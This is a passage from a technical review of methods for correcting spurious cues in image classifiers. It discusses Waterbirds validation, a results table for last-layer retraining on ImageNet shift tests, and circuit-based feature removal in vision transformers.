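Waterbirds makes correction easier than it would be in practice, because its validation set has the same number of each type of bird on land and water. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder on a skewed set. If they had drawn their validation images at random from data like the training set, about 14 of the roughly 1,200 would have been waterbirds on land. A single extra mistake would then lower accuracy on that group by about 7 percentage points, so settings chosen using that accuracy would partly reflect luck.

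Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on natural cues. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several of the methods. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four tests. The first adds ImageNet-W's watermark, and the second repaints photographs in the style of artworks. The third uses drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects. The fourth replaces a background from the object's own class with one from a random class.

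| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Watermark | Repainted photographs | Renditions | Random background |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 76.39 | −25.40 | −69.43 | −56.22 | −5.19 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.33 | −26.40 | −69.48 | −56.30 | −5.55 |
| Repainted training images | 75.94 | −25.93 | −63.99 | −53.24 | −5.66 |
| Changed training backgrounds | 76.03 | −25.01 | −68.41 | −54.51 | −4.67 |
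| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.25 | −6.18 | −61.00 | −54.89 | −3.82 |

Just Train Twice, which had reduced the largest loss on UrbanCars from 69 to 40 points, did not help on any of these tests. One likely reason is that most of the first network's errors on ImageNet are confusions between similar classes, so they are a poor way to identify the cues it relies on. Repeating the misclassified images mainly gives the second network more practice at telling similar classes apart.

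Last Layer Ensemble improved on ordinary training in every test, but by varying amounts. It recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to watermarks, an eighth of the accuracy lost on repainted photographs and only 1.3 of the 56 points lost on renditions. Training had included the same kinds of alteration as the watermark and repainted-photograph tests. The renditions are therefore a better indication of how well the method handles changes that nobody simulated, although drawings differ from photographs in more than texture.

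Last-layer retraining has had some success with natural cues, as in Moayeri and colleagues' correction of five ImageNet networks. Waterbirds may still make such corrections look easier than they are, because the bird and the background occupy separate parts of the picture. In Achara and colleagues' chest X-rays, the signs of sex and disease may overlap.

Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested their correction on ImageNet cues from the start. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a vision transformer. To trace how the resulting features lead to a class score m, they estimated how much a feature u in one layer influences m through a feature d in the next:

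I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) (∂d/∂u) (u − u₀)

Here u₀ is the median activation of u. The first factor measures how strongly d affects the score, and the second measures how strongly u affects d. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards, keeping the most important features in each layer. The result is a small diagram of the computation, called a circuit.

In a photograph of a freight car, the circuit showed features for graffiti, containers and wheels feeding into a freight car feature. The researchers switched off the graffiti feature and did the same for the known cues of six other classes, using one image per class to find the feature to switch off. The average AUC for telling photographs of the object from photographs of the cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.1 points. SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917 on the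 same seven classes.

These seven classes may be unusually easy to correct. Over all 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, SpuFix raised the AUC of two vision transformers of similar size by less than 0.01, compared with 0.063 on these seven. The method also depends on a person recognising the cue in the circuit, and Kim and colleagues already knew from earlier work that all seven classes had one.
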